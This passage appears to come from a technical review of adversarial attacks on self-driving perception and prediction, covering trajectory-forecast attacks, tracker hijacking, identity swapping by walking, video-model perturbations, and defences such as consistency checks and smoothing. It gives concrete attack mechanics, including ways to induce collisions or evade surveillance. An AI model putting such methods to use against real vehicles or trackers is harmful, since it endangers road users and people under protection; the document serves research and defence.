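It changes its steering towards that curvature, but no faster than a real car could, and moves 0.2 metres before aiming again. At 10 m/s, with the point one metre to the side, the curvature is 2/400, a turn of radius 200 metres. The sideways acceleration is v²κ = d/2, or 0.5 m/s². The speed cancels out, so the same offset produces the same sideways acceleration on a highway and in a side street, whereas a fixed limit on curvature would allow more sideways acceleration at higher speeds.

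The route also includes the car's first true position after the observed period, so the altered path joins smoothly with what the car does next. Yin and colleagues object that AdvDO's paths can drift from the original and end with an unnatural jump back to it.

In tests with two networks on Apolloscape and nuScenes, including one version with a map, SA-Attack raised the average error by 120% and the final error by 82%. None of its paths needed more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration, while about 10% of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' method needed more than 6 m/s², roughly the most an ordinary car can manage. SA-Attack did clearly more damage than that method on Trajectron++ and about the same on GRIP++.

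In this method, PGD doesn't account for the rebuilt path, because it computes the loss before the simulated car starts driving. Rebuilding the path could therefore remove the features that misled the network, although the results show that enough of them remained. AdvDO includes the vehicle's limits in the gradient computation from the start.

The error figures are hard to compare between studies. Yin and colleagues measured an average error of 1.66 metres for GRIP++ on Apolloscape with no attack, while Tan and colleagues report 0.013 metres for the same network and dataset. They probably measured different quantities, so the very small distances in TA4TP's results should be read with some caution.

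### When the old future no longer fits

Suppose a driver intends to turn left, and an attack alters the approach so that the car arrives too fast to make the turn. The network correctly predicts that the car will go straight. Comparing this prediction with the original left turn would still show a large error.

Schumann and colleagues therefore perturb the car's future controls as well as its past ones. The future path must stay close to the original so that the car can still complete its turn. Limits on the controls alone cannot ensure this, because small changes in steering add up over time. Schumann and colleagues therefore add a penalty of −ln(D − d) to the loss, where d is the distance from the original path and D is the largest distance allowed. The penalty grows without limit as d approaches D. If a step would make d exceed D, the attack halves the step until the path is within the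 limit.

The experiment tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which people turned in front of or behind an oncoming automated car. Positions were 0.1 seconds apart, and D was 0.9 metres. The table shows attacks that maximised the average error.

| Attack | Average error | Average acceleration | Largest shift of a past position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² | – |
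| Positions | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Zhang's method | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Controls, past only | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Controls, past and future | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

The two attacks on positions produced paths that no car could drive. Their average curvature was at least 20 per metre, a turning radius of five centimetres or less. Zhang and colleagues' method looks so much worse here than in the tests by Yin and colleagues partly because positions are 0.1 seconds apart instead of half a second, so the same shifts need 25 times as much acceleration. Schumann and colleagues add that L-GAP includes some collisions, whose extreme accelerations loosen any limit based on the dataset.

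The last row probably understates what an attacker can do within the limits. When the attack maximised only the error at the last point, under both the past and future limits, the average error reached 0.58 metres, more than double the 0.25 metres PGD reached by maximising the average error itself. The same allowed set therefore contained a better perturbation, which PGD missed because of the loss it used. With the last-point loss, adding the future limit cut the average error from 1.06 to 0.58 metres, a much smaller drop than the one from 1.03 to 0.25 metres with the average-error loss.

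Even without realistic limits, the attack rarely achieved the more specific goal of making the network predict a collision. The share of predictions that contained a collision rose only from 1.5% to about 2%, whether the attack changed positions or controls. This is partly because, in these scenes, many wrong predictions had the turning car turn too widely or too sharply to hit the oncoming one.

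Schumann and colleagues also tried to hide a real collision. They changed a car's past path so little that the prediction stayed normal, and changed its future path so that it hit the automated car. This worked in 72% of scenes when they perturbed the controls, although the past positions moved by no more than 7 centimetres on average. The attack therefore depends less on fooling the network than on the driver doing something dangerous and unforeseeable. The forecast covered only the last 1.2 seconds, so the automated car would have had little time to respond.

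### Searching without gradients or motion limits

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *DTP-Attack* that rigid motion limits can trap a search in poor solutions. Their attack searches without these limits. It also needs no gradients, only a yes-or-no answer on whether the forecast is wrong enough. For a false lane change, for example, the forecast must be off by an average of at least two metres to the chosen side.

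The search starts from a random altered path that already fools the network, which may be far from the original. It then alternates two moves:

1. Step sideways, keeping roughly the same distance from the original path, to explore other paths that still fool the network.
2. Step towards the original path, and take a smaller step if the network is no longer fooled.

In one example, the measured difference between the altered and original paths fell from 9.48 to 1.20 metres after 24 queries, and to 0.29 metres after 2,007. In the main tests, which allowed 1,000 queries per scene, the attack changed the apparent manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of scenes, depending on the network and dataset. The rate was lowest for Trajectron++ with a road map. When the attack aimed to increase the error instead, the average error grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2.

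These success rates count only paths that passed a final check of vehicle dynamics. Staying close to the original path does not guarantee passing. Positions in both datasets are half a second apart, so shifting them by 0.45 metres in alternating directions would require an acceleration of 7.2 m/s². The paper does not separate failures of this check from cases where the search found no misleading path, so its results don't show how often closeness alone kept the motion realistic.

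The size of the errors also depends on the chosen threshold. The search stays near the point where the answer changes from yes to no, so the average sideways errors lie between 2.01 and 2.33 metres. An attack that maximised the error within a fixed limit might do more damage. The attacker does not need the network's weights, but someone has to compare the network's forecasts with the threshold, and a car on the road does not normally reveal its forecasts.

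### Do realistic limits make attacks weaker?

On L-GAP, requiring the attack to use drivable motion cut the average error from about 4 metres to 1 metre. This drop is little evidence of how safe the network is, since no driver could have carried out the stronger attack and a simple check on acceleration would have caught it. The limit on future motion, by contrast, also excludes paths that a car can drive. An attacker who doesn't intend to complete the original turn could still use those paths, although the original turn would then be the wrong standard for judging the forecast.

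Attacks can also be effective under realistic limits. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) used the control-based PGD attack to test a defence on two networks, and added rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. The table shows the average error in metres without the defence, for different limits on how far the path could stray.

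| Network and dataset | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.26 | 2.95 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 6.34 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On rounD, at the smallest limit, the attack multiplied Trajectron++'s error by 43 but raised ADAPT's by only 22%. Trajectron++ was more accurate than ADAPT before the attack. The choice of network can therefore matter more than whether the limit is 0.25 metres or one metre, and a result from one network is weak evidence about realistic attacks in general.

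### From a computed path to the road

Even a drivable path is hard to drive exactly. The review *SoK* (2025) calls precision the key challenge for attacks that use real vehicles. Tan and colleagues tested a small part of this problem by adding random noise to their altered paths, moving each point by up to 2% of the average distance between points. For a car that covers five metres between points, that is up to ten centimetres. With the noise, the predictions were 0.10 to 0.51 metres from the chosen paths, compared with 0.03 to 0.28 metres without it. Real driving errors may be larger, and they tend to build up instead of varying at random from point to point.

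The attack's effect may also be brief. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the network's input mixes the computed path with stretches of normal driving. The attack loses influence as normal driving fills more of the input.

The right limit depends on what the attacker changes. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023) perturbs the map that some networks also use, and leaves the vehicle's path unchanged. When the map is an image, the attack can use ordinary limits of 0.03 or 0.06 on each pixel, because the laws of motion don't constrain how neighbouring pixels differ.

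An attacker can also make a stationary vehicle appear to move. *SoK* describes an attack that places objects around a parked car to disturb its detection by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The self-driving car then brakes hard to give way to the parked car. This false motion does not have to stay within the limits of a real vehicle, but the attacker still has to get it past the tracking system that links detections from one frame to the next.

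## How can an attack stay consistent across video frames?

Software called a tracker links objects detected in successive camera frames into paths, which a self-driving car uses for planning. An attacker who runs PGD on each frame separately may fool the system in most frames and still leave the path almost unchanged, because the tracker also uses information stored from earlier frames.

Separate PGD runs produce unrelated noise patterns, even on nearly identical frames, because the random start affects which of many similarly effective perturbations PGD finds. A tracker stores positions, not noise, so the patterns can differ as long as they shift the detected position consistently. If every pattern moves a car's detected position 20 pixels to the right, the tracker's estimate ends up 20 pixels off. If the shift is randomly left or right in each frame, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical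 error falls to about 8 pixels in a tracker that gives each new position a weight of 0.3 and its previous estimate a weight of 0.7.

### How a tracker discounts one bad frame

In a common design, a detector first draws a box around every object in the frame. The tracker keeps a Kalman filter for each object, which stores an estimate of its position and velocity. The filter predicts where the object should be now, the tracker looks for a detected box near that prediction, and the filter then corrects its estimate:

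new position = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

The gain K is P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the detector's error. If P is 30 and R is 70, K is 0.3.

Suppose a car ahead stays at pixel 100, and an attack makes the detector place it at 130 in one frame. With a gain of 0.3, the filter moves its position estimate by only 0.3 × 30 = 9 pixels, to 109. It also corrects the velocity with a smaller gain of, say, 0.05, which gives the car a false speed of 1.5 pixels per frame. The next prediction is therefore 110.5, and the next true detection starts to move the estimate back toward 100.

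Trackers also tolerate missing detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses typical settings for a 30-frame-per-second camera. The tracker starts a track only after detecting an object in six frames, and deletes it only after 60 frames without a match. An attack must therefore hide a car from the detector for two seconds without a break to get its track deleted.

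Jia and colleagues put the necessary success rate at 98% or more per frame, which they say no existing attack could reach. Even at 98%, an attack would succeed on all 60 frames only about 30% of the time if the frames are independent, because small chances of failure accumulate, as in the earlier example of a 50-step run.

### Turning the memory against the tracker

Jia and colleagues found that an attacker can do more by adding a false box than by only hiding the true one. Their attack, tracker hijacking, removes the true box and creates another slightly to one side. It places the false box as far from the tracker's prediction as possible while ensuring that the tracker still accepts the box as the same car.

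The table continues the example, assuming that the tracker accepts any detection within 30 pixels of its prediction.

| False frame | Prediction | False detection | New position | New velocity | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 109 | 1.5 | 110.5 |
| 2 | 110.5 | 140.5 | 119.5 | 3.0 | 122.5 |
| 3 | 122.5 | 152.5 | 131.5 | 4.5 | 136 |

If the attack stops after two frames, the real car is 22.5 pixels from the prediction, and the tracker finds it again. After three frames, the distance is 36 pixels, and the tracker no longer links the car to its track. Because the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for a while to withstand brief errors, the old track moves on at 4.5 pixels per frame and could drift 270 pixels before it is deleted. The real car has no track for six frames.

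On 20 clips of recorded driving, hijacking needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only targeted the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. The attack uses Adam to optimise a patch on the car. It needs the false box only in the first attacked frame and can hide the car in later ones. The false box has to stay within the tracker's tolerance, so the attacker can't place it freely, but the effect outlasts the attack.

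### Starting from the last frame's perturbation

Some trackers follow a single object, as a camera drone does. They store a picture of the object from the first frame and search each new frame for the best match. *SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) tried to make such a tracker follow a false path that moved by a random amount in each frame. It counted a frame as a success if the tracker's box was within 20 pixels of the intended point.

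The initial attack applied the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, to all frames or only some. On skipped frames, it reused the last perturbation.

| Frames attacked | Successful frames | Average change per pixel value, out of 255 | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 69.6% | 5.9 | 326 ms |
| Every tenth frame | 53.7% | 3.4 | 190 ms |
| A random tenth of frames | 17.8% | 6.0 | 39 ms |

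Attacking every frame worked fairly well, but it was about ten times too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second. Reused perturbations lost much of their effect as the scene changed. With random frames, the perturbation in use is on average about twice as old as with every tenth frame, which helps explain the lower success rate. The comparison is uneven, though, because the runs on every tenth frame averaged 4.6 gradient steps per frame, while ten steps on every tenth frame would average only one.

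SPARK, the remedy that Guo and colleagues propose, attacks every frame but starts from the previous perturbation:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Eₜ is the perturbation for frame t, and eₜ is a small change found by signed gradient steps followed by clipping. The attack restarts every 30 frames with ten steps and takes two steps on each frame in between. Each step changes a pixel value by 0.3, so two steps can change it by at most 0.6. A penalty keeps most of the changes close to zero. This approach rules out large changes from one frame to the next, but it needs far less computation.

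SPARK succeeded in 74.6% of frames on a tracker built on the small AlexNet network, compared with 38.8% for the basic iterative method with the same number of steps, and its average perturbation was about a third smaller. (Another table in the paper gives 78.9%, but that figure and the perturbation size listed with it match the untargeted results.) On a tracker built on the larger ResNet-50, the rates were only 23.8% and 17.1%. SPARK took 62 milliseconds per frame, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. These rates count frames individually, so they do not measure how often the tracker followed the whole false path.

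### Making a false motion history last

A network that forecasts a vehicle's path also has a kind of memory because it receives past positions, and a brief attack loses its effect as normal positions fill that history. *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* proposes OMP-Attack to address this. It uses the trick described earlier of making a parked car appear to move, here with pieces of cardboard. An earlier attack of this kind, SP-Attack, accounts for only the newest of the five positions the network receives.

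OMP-Attack plans for five moments in a row. For each moment, it runs PGD on the newest position and heading alone, so the gradients for different moments don't interfere with one another. It clips the results to the range of errors that randomly placed cardboard produced. Then it joins the five results into a sequence and searches for placements of three pieces of cardboard that reproduce the sequence as closely as possible.

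The test used 50 scenes from nuScenes. The table shows how often the parked car and the self-driving car collided, defined as overlapping at some point in the next six time steps.

| Attack | Three steps before the planned moment | Two steps before | One step before | Planned moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Attack | 26% | 10% | 24% | 42% |
| OMP-Attack | 38% | 58% | 52% | 64% |

The longer plan alone is not enough. When OMP-Attack used SP-Attack's simpler way of choosing the locations, its collision rate at the planned moment fell from 64% to 34%, which is lower than SP-Attack's.

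OMP-Attack is also less sensitive to where the self-driving car is. Both attacks try to bring the parked car's forecast path close to the self-driving car's planned path. Without an attack, the average distance between them was 8.9 metres. SP-Attack reduced it to 7.2 metres, but when the self-driving car was 10 centimetres from the planned spot, the distance rose to 10.3 metres. OMP-Attack kept it below 7.5 metres for deviations of up to a metre. Part of this robustness probably comes from the search, which treats each piece of cardboard as a single point, so the cardboard's exact size and angle matter less.

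### Confusing a tracker by walking

All the attacks on trackers so far falsify the detector or LiDAR output. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, leave the detections correct and change only how a person walks. They also note that Jia and colleagues had tested hijacking only on digital images with a single tracked object.

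The AdvTraj attack makes a tracker swap two people's identity numbers, so that a surveillance system that was following the attacker follows a bystander instead. It exploits the tracker's method of matching people to predictions, which chooses the combination with the smallest total mismatch even if one person's own match gets worse.

Suppose the attacker hurries up behind the bystander and then stops abruptly. The Kalman filter expects the attacker to keep moving, so it predicts a position of 10.0 metres along the path, but the attacker is at 9.5. It predicts 9.9 metres for the bystander, who is at 10.0. The correct matching has a total error of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 metres. Swapping the two gives 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 metres, so the tracker swaps them. (Real trackers usually compare the overlap of boxes instead of distances.)

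AdvTraj calculates the attacker's next position in each frame. It takes a few gradient steps on the total mismatch of the swapped matching, then limits the movement to 0.35 metres, or 3.5 metres per second at ten frames per second. This is close to PGD, but it optimises two numbers per frame instead of thousands of pixels. The attack differentiates through the camera's geometry and the filter's prediction, but not through the matching, which changes in jumps.

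In simulation, AdvTraj swapped the identities in every run against SORT, the tracker it was built for. Against five other trackers, it succeeded in 45% to 93% of runs, while people crossing paths at random caused wrong identities in at most 16%.

Real people cannot calculate such steps as they walk, so Wang and colleagues reduced the attack to two manoeuvres. An attacker behind the bystander hurries and then stops, and one in front waits and then hurries. These succeeded in at most 45% of trials, while ordinary crossings caused errors up to 20% of the time. Against StrongSORT, a tracker that also compares people's appearance and adapts its filter to noisy detections, the attack worked in only one setting, in 15% of attempts. The real trials also had an easier standard for success. They required only one transferred identity, while the simulations required a complete and lasting swap.

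An attacker who only walks has very little freedom and has to get close to the bystander. But the movement is real and every camera frame is genuine, so the attack needs no access to the video and does not depend on a particular detector.

### Building consistency into the perturbation

An attacker can also choose a form of perturbation that cannot change arbitrarily between frames, which leaves fewer numbers to optimise. The table gives examples for 30 colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels.

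| Form of the perturbation | Numbers the attacker chooses |
|---|---|
| Separate noise for each frame | 4.5 million |
| One noise pattern for all frames | 150,528 |
| Printed disc, 48 pixels across | about 5,400 |
| Object's path, bent by four slow waves in each direction | 8 |

An attacker who can adjust fewer numbers generally has less control over the outputs, as the limits on shared perturbations suggest. But the perturbation may keep working in frames the attacker has not seen.

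### One pattern for a whole video

In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM2, a model that follows an object through a video after a user marks it in the first frame. SAM2 stores features from earlier frames and uses them to find the object again. The attack, DistractAttack, takes the usual signed steps and clips the result. One version applies the same perturbation to every frame of a video, while the other changes only the first frame.

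The loss has three parts. The first removes the outline from the true object. The second moves it to distractors, which are other parts of the scene that SAM2 could confuse with the object. The third makes the object's features resemble those of the distractors. To find good distractors, the attack runs SAM2 on the clean and perturbed videos side by side and keeps a list of those that recur. Updates from different frames then push towards the same few distractors instead of a new one each time.

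The table shows a tracking-quality score, where 1 is perfect. The best earlier attack differs between the columns.

| Attack | All frames, budget 8/255 | First frame only, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| SegPGD | 0.735 | 0.775 |
| Best earlier attack | 0.689 | 0.172 |
| DistractAttack, removing the outline only | 0.631 | 0.497 |
| DistractAttack, full loss | 0.420 | 0.076 |

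Changing only the first frame did far more damage, even with half the budget. SAM2 uses that frame to identify what to follow, so an error there enters the memory and affects every later frame. The perturbation also only has to work on one image.

The two versions cause different errors, however. After an attack on the first frame, SAM2 mostly predicted that the object had disappeared, at a rate of 66% compared with 16% for the shared perturbation. It drifted to something else slightly more often with the shared perturbation (11%) than with the first-frame attack (9%). The first-frame attack is therefore much less useful than the quality scores suggest for an attacker who wants the model to follow a different object. Neither version lets the attacker choose that object in advance.

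The shared perturbation had not reached its full strength after the ten passes used in the table. With 15 passes the score fell to 0.343, lower than the 0.390 reached by doubling the budget. Some of the differences between attacks may therefore reflect how quickly they improve. The effect also fades over time. When Gebremedhin and colleagues optimised the pattern on the first 100 frames of ten videos and tested it on up to 1,000, the quality score rose by 28.7%, compared with 46.1% for UAP-SAM2, an earlier attack that compares only consecutive frames.

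### One texture seen from many angles

A printed texture stays the same, but its image changes in size, angle and visibility as the camera and the object move. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) wanted a single texture that makes video models incorrectly predict what a person is doing or about to do, in videos the attacker has never seen.

The attack starts with a record of how a flat patch on an object would appear in every frame of each training video. A matrix called a homography places the texture in the image with the right perspective, and a mask removes any part that a hand or another object hides. The attack can then compute the gradient with respect to the texture itself through all these views.

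Xia and colleagues found that the gradients from different videos often conflicted. Their attack, TARA, therefore works in two stages. It first makes the model's internal representations of the attacked videos similar to one another and different from the clean versions, which gives the videos a common direction. Then it lowers the probability of the correct answers, giving more weight to videos where less of the texture is visible.

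On new kitchen videos, TARA changed 41.1% of the models' correct next-action predictions to wrong ones. The best rival, which averages the loss over the same recorded views, changed 35.7%, and a plain black disc changed 4.4%. Without its first stage, TARA changed 36.4%. When Xia and colleagues instead optimised the texture with its position fixed at the centre of the image, it changed only 6.6%, barely more than the black disc. Most of the gain therefore comes from training on realistic views, and only a small part from resolving the conflicts between videos.

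A printed version changed 32.1% of one model's predictions about the next action and 28.2% of its judgements of the current one. The rival texture, also printed, changed 28.6% of the predictions and 23.1% of the judgements. The attacker cannot choose how the camera sees the texture, and any wrong answer counts as a success here. But once the texture is in place, the attacker does not need to change anything.

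### Bending a path with a few numbers

Some models turn a photograph into a video and let the user draw the path that an object should take. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlAttack*, attack this path and leave the photograph unchanged. They describe the perturbation by a small false velocity vₜ in each frame, and add up the velocities to get the shift in position:

uₜ = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ

A velocity of half a pixel per frame never makes the object jump, but after 16 frames the object is eight pixels off its path. The velocities are sums of a few slow cosine waves, so the attacker chooses only the strength of each wave. As with the car controls described earlier, this rules out zigzags but allows a steady drift.

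In the black-box version, the attacker changes the path given to the model, then generates videos and measures the object's motion to estimate which way to adjust the waves. The white-box version applies the same kind of smooth shift inside the model, to the places where the model reads features along the path, and can use gradients.

Across four models, the white-box attack succeeded on 90% to 94% of videos and the black-box attack on 81% to 89%. An attack counted as successful if it increased the object's distance from the intended path by any amount. The average distance rose by 19% to 32% in the white-box tests and by 9% to 13% in the black-box tests. Part of the black-box result follows from the test's design, because a model that faithfully follows the altered path will depart from the original one.

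The comparison with less consistent perturbations is more informative. Xu and colleagues ran it on one of the models, AnyI2V, where the average distance without an attack was 27.7.

| Version | Success, white-box | Distance, white-box | Success, black-box | Distance, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent change at each step | 35% | 30.2 | 22% | 28.4 |
| No adding up of velocities | 23% | 27.9 | 15% | 26.4 |
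| Full attack | 92% | 35.6 | 85% | 31.3 |

Independent changes had much less effect, which is consistent with the model smoothing out brief disturbances. Xu and colleagues write that leaving out the adding-up step does less harm than making the changes independent, but their figures show the opposite. The full attack cannot produce a sudden jump or a sharp detour, but it searches over so few numbers that trial and error can replace gradients.

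### Attacking the links between frames

Another design builds consistency into the loss. *MEDUSA* (2026) alters a photograph so that a video model cannot animate it, which could protect people from fake videos of themselves. It starts from the premise that ordinary single-frame attacks cause only superficial flaws, because video models have learned strong priors about how things move.

Many video models use temporal attention to link frames. Temporal attention can be written as a matrix whose rows each give the weights one frame places on all the frames. If every row is the same, every frame draws on the same mixture, and the video barely moves. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of a single row.

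Rank changes in jumps, so MEDUSA instead minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. With three frames, the nuclear norm is 3 if each frame draws only on itself, and 1, the lowest possible value, if each draws equally on all three. Pushing the matrix towards one fixed pattern is more direct but makes the gradients too small to be useful. The attacker cannot choose the motion, since this loss can only freeze the video, but a change to one still image affects every frame the model generates.

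When several models process the same scene, an attacker can also coordinate the targets so that the models' outputs agree with one another and change plausibly from frame to frame. This approach, used in *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih et al., 2025), helps the attack pass consistency checks.

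## Can the structure of the output help defenders?

An attacker only has to change one label to fool a classifier, but a forged map, path or video also has to be consistent with itself, with the laws of motion and with the system's other sensors. Defenders can check for this consistency. A good check flags a large share of attacks (its detection rate) and a small share of normal inputs (its false-alarm rate).

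### Comparing overlapping crops

A segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to label it. If a defender cuts two overlapping crops from a clean photograph and runs the network on each, the labels in the shared area mostly match. Attackers usually tune a perturbation on the whole image, and cropping weakens the perturbation, so the labels in the shared area of an attacked image tend to differ between the two crops.

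Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) built a detector on this idea in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*. It cuts random pairs of 512-pixel-square crops from an image, offset from each other by 32 to 64 pixels, and measures the mean overlap between their labels in the shared area. It flags the image if it scores lower than every clean image in a reference set.

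They tested it on Cityscapes against Houdini and one other attack, both of which replaced the whole label map with a cartoon cat or a single colour. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Against Houdini, the AUC was 92% to 97% with one pair of crops and 100% with five or more. At 100%, some threshold catches every attack in the test without a false alarm, although a threshold chosen in advance may do worse.

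The detector still worked when the attacker knew about it. Xiao and colleagues optimised perturbations to produce the target on the whole image and on up to 50 random crops, and the AUC stayed near 100%. They attribute this to the number of possible crops, about 788,000 for a Cityscapes image. A simpler detector, which compares the labels before and after blurring the image, did almost as well until the attacker included the blur in the optimisation. Its AUC then fell to 0% in some settings, meaning that it rated every attacked image as less suspicious than every clean one.

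An attack that erases a single car would leave most crops unchanged, so it might be harder to catch than these complete replacements.

A defender could also compare two networks. Perturbations that changed at least 96% of the pixels as intended on one network barely worked on copies trained from different starting points. The comparison would help only if the attacker could not optimise against both networks.

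### Comparing neighbouring frames

Defenders can run a similar check across the frames of a video. *PAT* (2021) describes a detector that compares each frame with the ones before and after it. The detector learns from frames with ordinary random noise, so the defender doesn't need examples of real attacks. But the detector has to wait for the next frame before it can check the current one.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies the idea to laser scans. The defence predicts where each object should be and flags detections that don't match. For fake vehicles inserted into a single frame, it had a detection success rate of over 98% and a recall of 91%. Single-frame fakes are an easy case, though, and this kind of check could miss the tracker hijacking described earlier, which keeps its false box close to the predicted position.

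Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of check in *AD2*. Their detector compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares the current images with the previous ones. They trained it to recognise three attacks: sound waves that blur the image, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and small pixel changes that create ghost objects. On a new route in a driving simulator, it caught all 2,670 attacked samples and raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean ones.

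These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The test used the same three attacks as the training, and the attackers did not know about the detector. CyberDet, an earlier detector, was right 98.1% of the time on the same data, so the task may be fairly easy for a network trained on the attacks. Two methods that look for unusual images, without training on attacks, recognised the blur but could not tell images with ghost objects from clean ones.

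Even a tiny false-alarm rate can matter in a video. With no false alarms in 1,780 independent samples, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At the simulator's 20 frames per second, that rate would produce about two false alarms a minute.

### Comparing appearance with motion

An attacker may be able to make a detector label a pedestrian as a car, but the pedestrian will still walk. PercepGuard, the defence in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), checks whether an object's label fits its movement. It detected 96% of attacks on average in real-world tests with displayed and projected patches.

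PercepGuard measures movement with the same camera that the attacker is trying to fool, so an attack can falsify both sides of the comparison. Xie and colleagues showed that attackers can pass such consistency checks by optimising for agreement. Checks can still make attacks harder. VOGUES, for example, validates an object by estimating its component parts. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report that attackers who knew about this defence needed perturbations 30 times stronger than in earlier work.

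A separate sensor makes the comparison harder to defeat. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies how to protect a port from uncrewed attack boats, using a camera to identify each boat's type and radar to measure its motion. Patches added digitally to images of the hulls hid a boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, but the radar still shows the boat, and that mismatch is itself suspicious. None of the 420 patch configurations made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless. A physical disguise could, for instance by making the boat look like a fishing vessel.

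Reifschneider therefore assumed that the camera had already accepted the disguise, and tested two checks on the boat's motion. One flags boats moving too fast for their apparent type, and the other flags boats approaching the protected site too quickly. The test used recorded approaches by ordinary vessels, with transponder data in place of radar, and replaced the end of each with a simulated attack.

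The approach check flagged 94% to 95% of boats labelled as recreational that headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots, while the speed check flagged only 12%, presumably because many recreational boats travel that fast but few head straight for the site. Together, the checks raised false alarms for 4.9% of all traffic and 12.3% of recreational boats.

An attacker can avoid both checks by approaching slowly, but then needs at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles, so the checks have some value even against an attacker who knows the thresholds. But a boat that passes nearby and turns late can cut the warning time to about a minute.

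### Protecting path forecasts

Some defences try to make the forecast itself harder to corrupt. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack scales down the whole perturbation until a car could drive the resulting path, noticed that attacked paths change acceleration unusually often. They tried augmenting the training data with randomly perturbed paths and smoothing the input paths before they reach the network. The attacker knew about each defence and included it in the gradient calculation.

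| Defence | Error under attack | Error without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and smoothing during training | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, without retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious paths, without retraining | −12% | +6% |

The paper's introduction gives the best reduction as 28%. In the false lane change described earlier, the training-time defence reduced the predicted drift from 1.27 to 0.91 metres, so the self-driving car would brake at 6 m/s² instead of 12. But the attack more than tripled the average error on the same dataset, so a 26% reduction would still leave the error at roughly two and a half times its normal level.

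Zhang and colleagues detected suspicious paths by measuring how much the acceleration varies. This method caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths, because some normal drivers speed up and slow down a lot too. If one vehicle in 1,000 were attacking, the detector would flag about 300 normal vehicles for every attacker it caught. It is therefore useful only if the response to an alarm is mild, such as smoothing the path.

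Cao and colleagues instead trained the AgentFormer network on attacked paths. Training on AdvDO's paths, which a real car can drive, reduced the average error under AdvDO by 25%, from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. The error without an attack was 1.83 metres, so the attack had added 1.56 metres, and training removed 54% of that. This matches the 54% gain in robustness that Cao and colleagues report.

The training also made forecasts worse when there was no attack, raising the miss rate (the share of forecasts that stray too far from the true path) from 28.2% to 35.1%. Training on the older attack, which allows some impossible motion, gave worse results on both measures, with an error of 2.81 metres under AdvDO and a miss rate of 37.8% without an attack. Realistic attacks therefore seem to make better training data. But training on AdvDO did not protect against the older attack, under which the error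 rose slightly from the original network's 2.34 metres to 2.42.

Schumann and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, which averages the forecasts for 20 noisy copies of a vehicle's past path. They added the noise either to the positions or to the controls. Adding it to the controls keeps the noisy paths closer to what a car can drive. The table shows one of the better settings for each network and dataset, with the average error in metres before and after smoothing. The last two columns are for attacks that could move the path by up to 0.25 metres or one metre.

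| Network and dataset | Noise added to | No attack | 0.25 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | controls | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | controls, also in training | 0.12 → 0.38 | 4.99 → 0.49 | 6.34 → 1.10 |
| ADAPT, rounD | controls | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

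The smoothing that gave the largest improvement also tripled the normal error of Trajectron++ on rounD, so the abstract's statement that smoothing does not compromise normal accuracy does not hold in that case. The wrong setting can also make an attack more damaging. Without retraining, strong noise on the controls raised the same network's error under the smaller attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

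Schumann and colleagues do not state whether they optimised the attacks against the smoothed forecasts or only against the original network. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can average the gradient over many noisy copies, which might undo part of the improvement. Schumann and colleagues leave mathematical guarantees to future work.

### Cleaning up a robot's instructions

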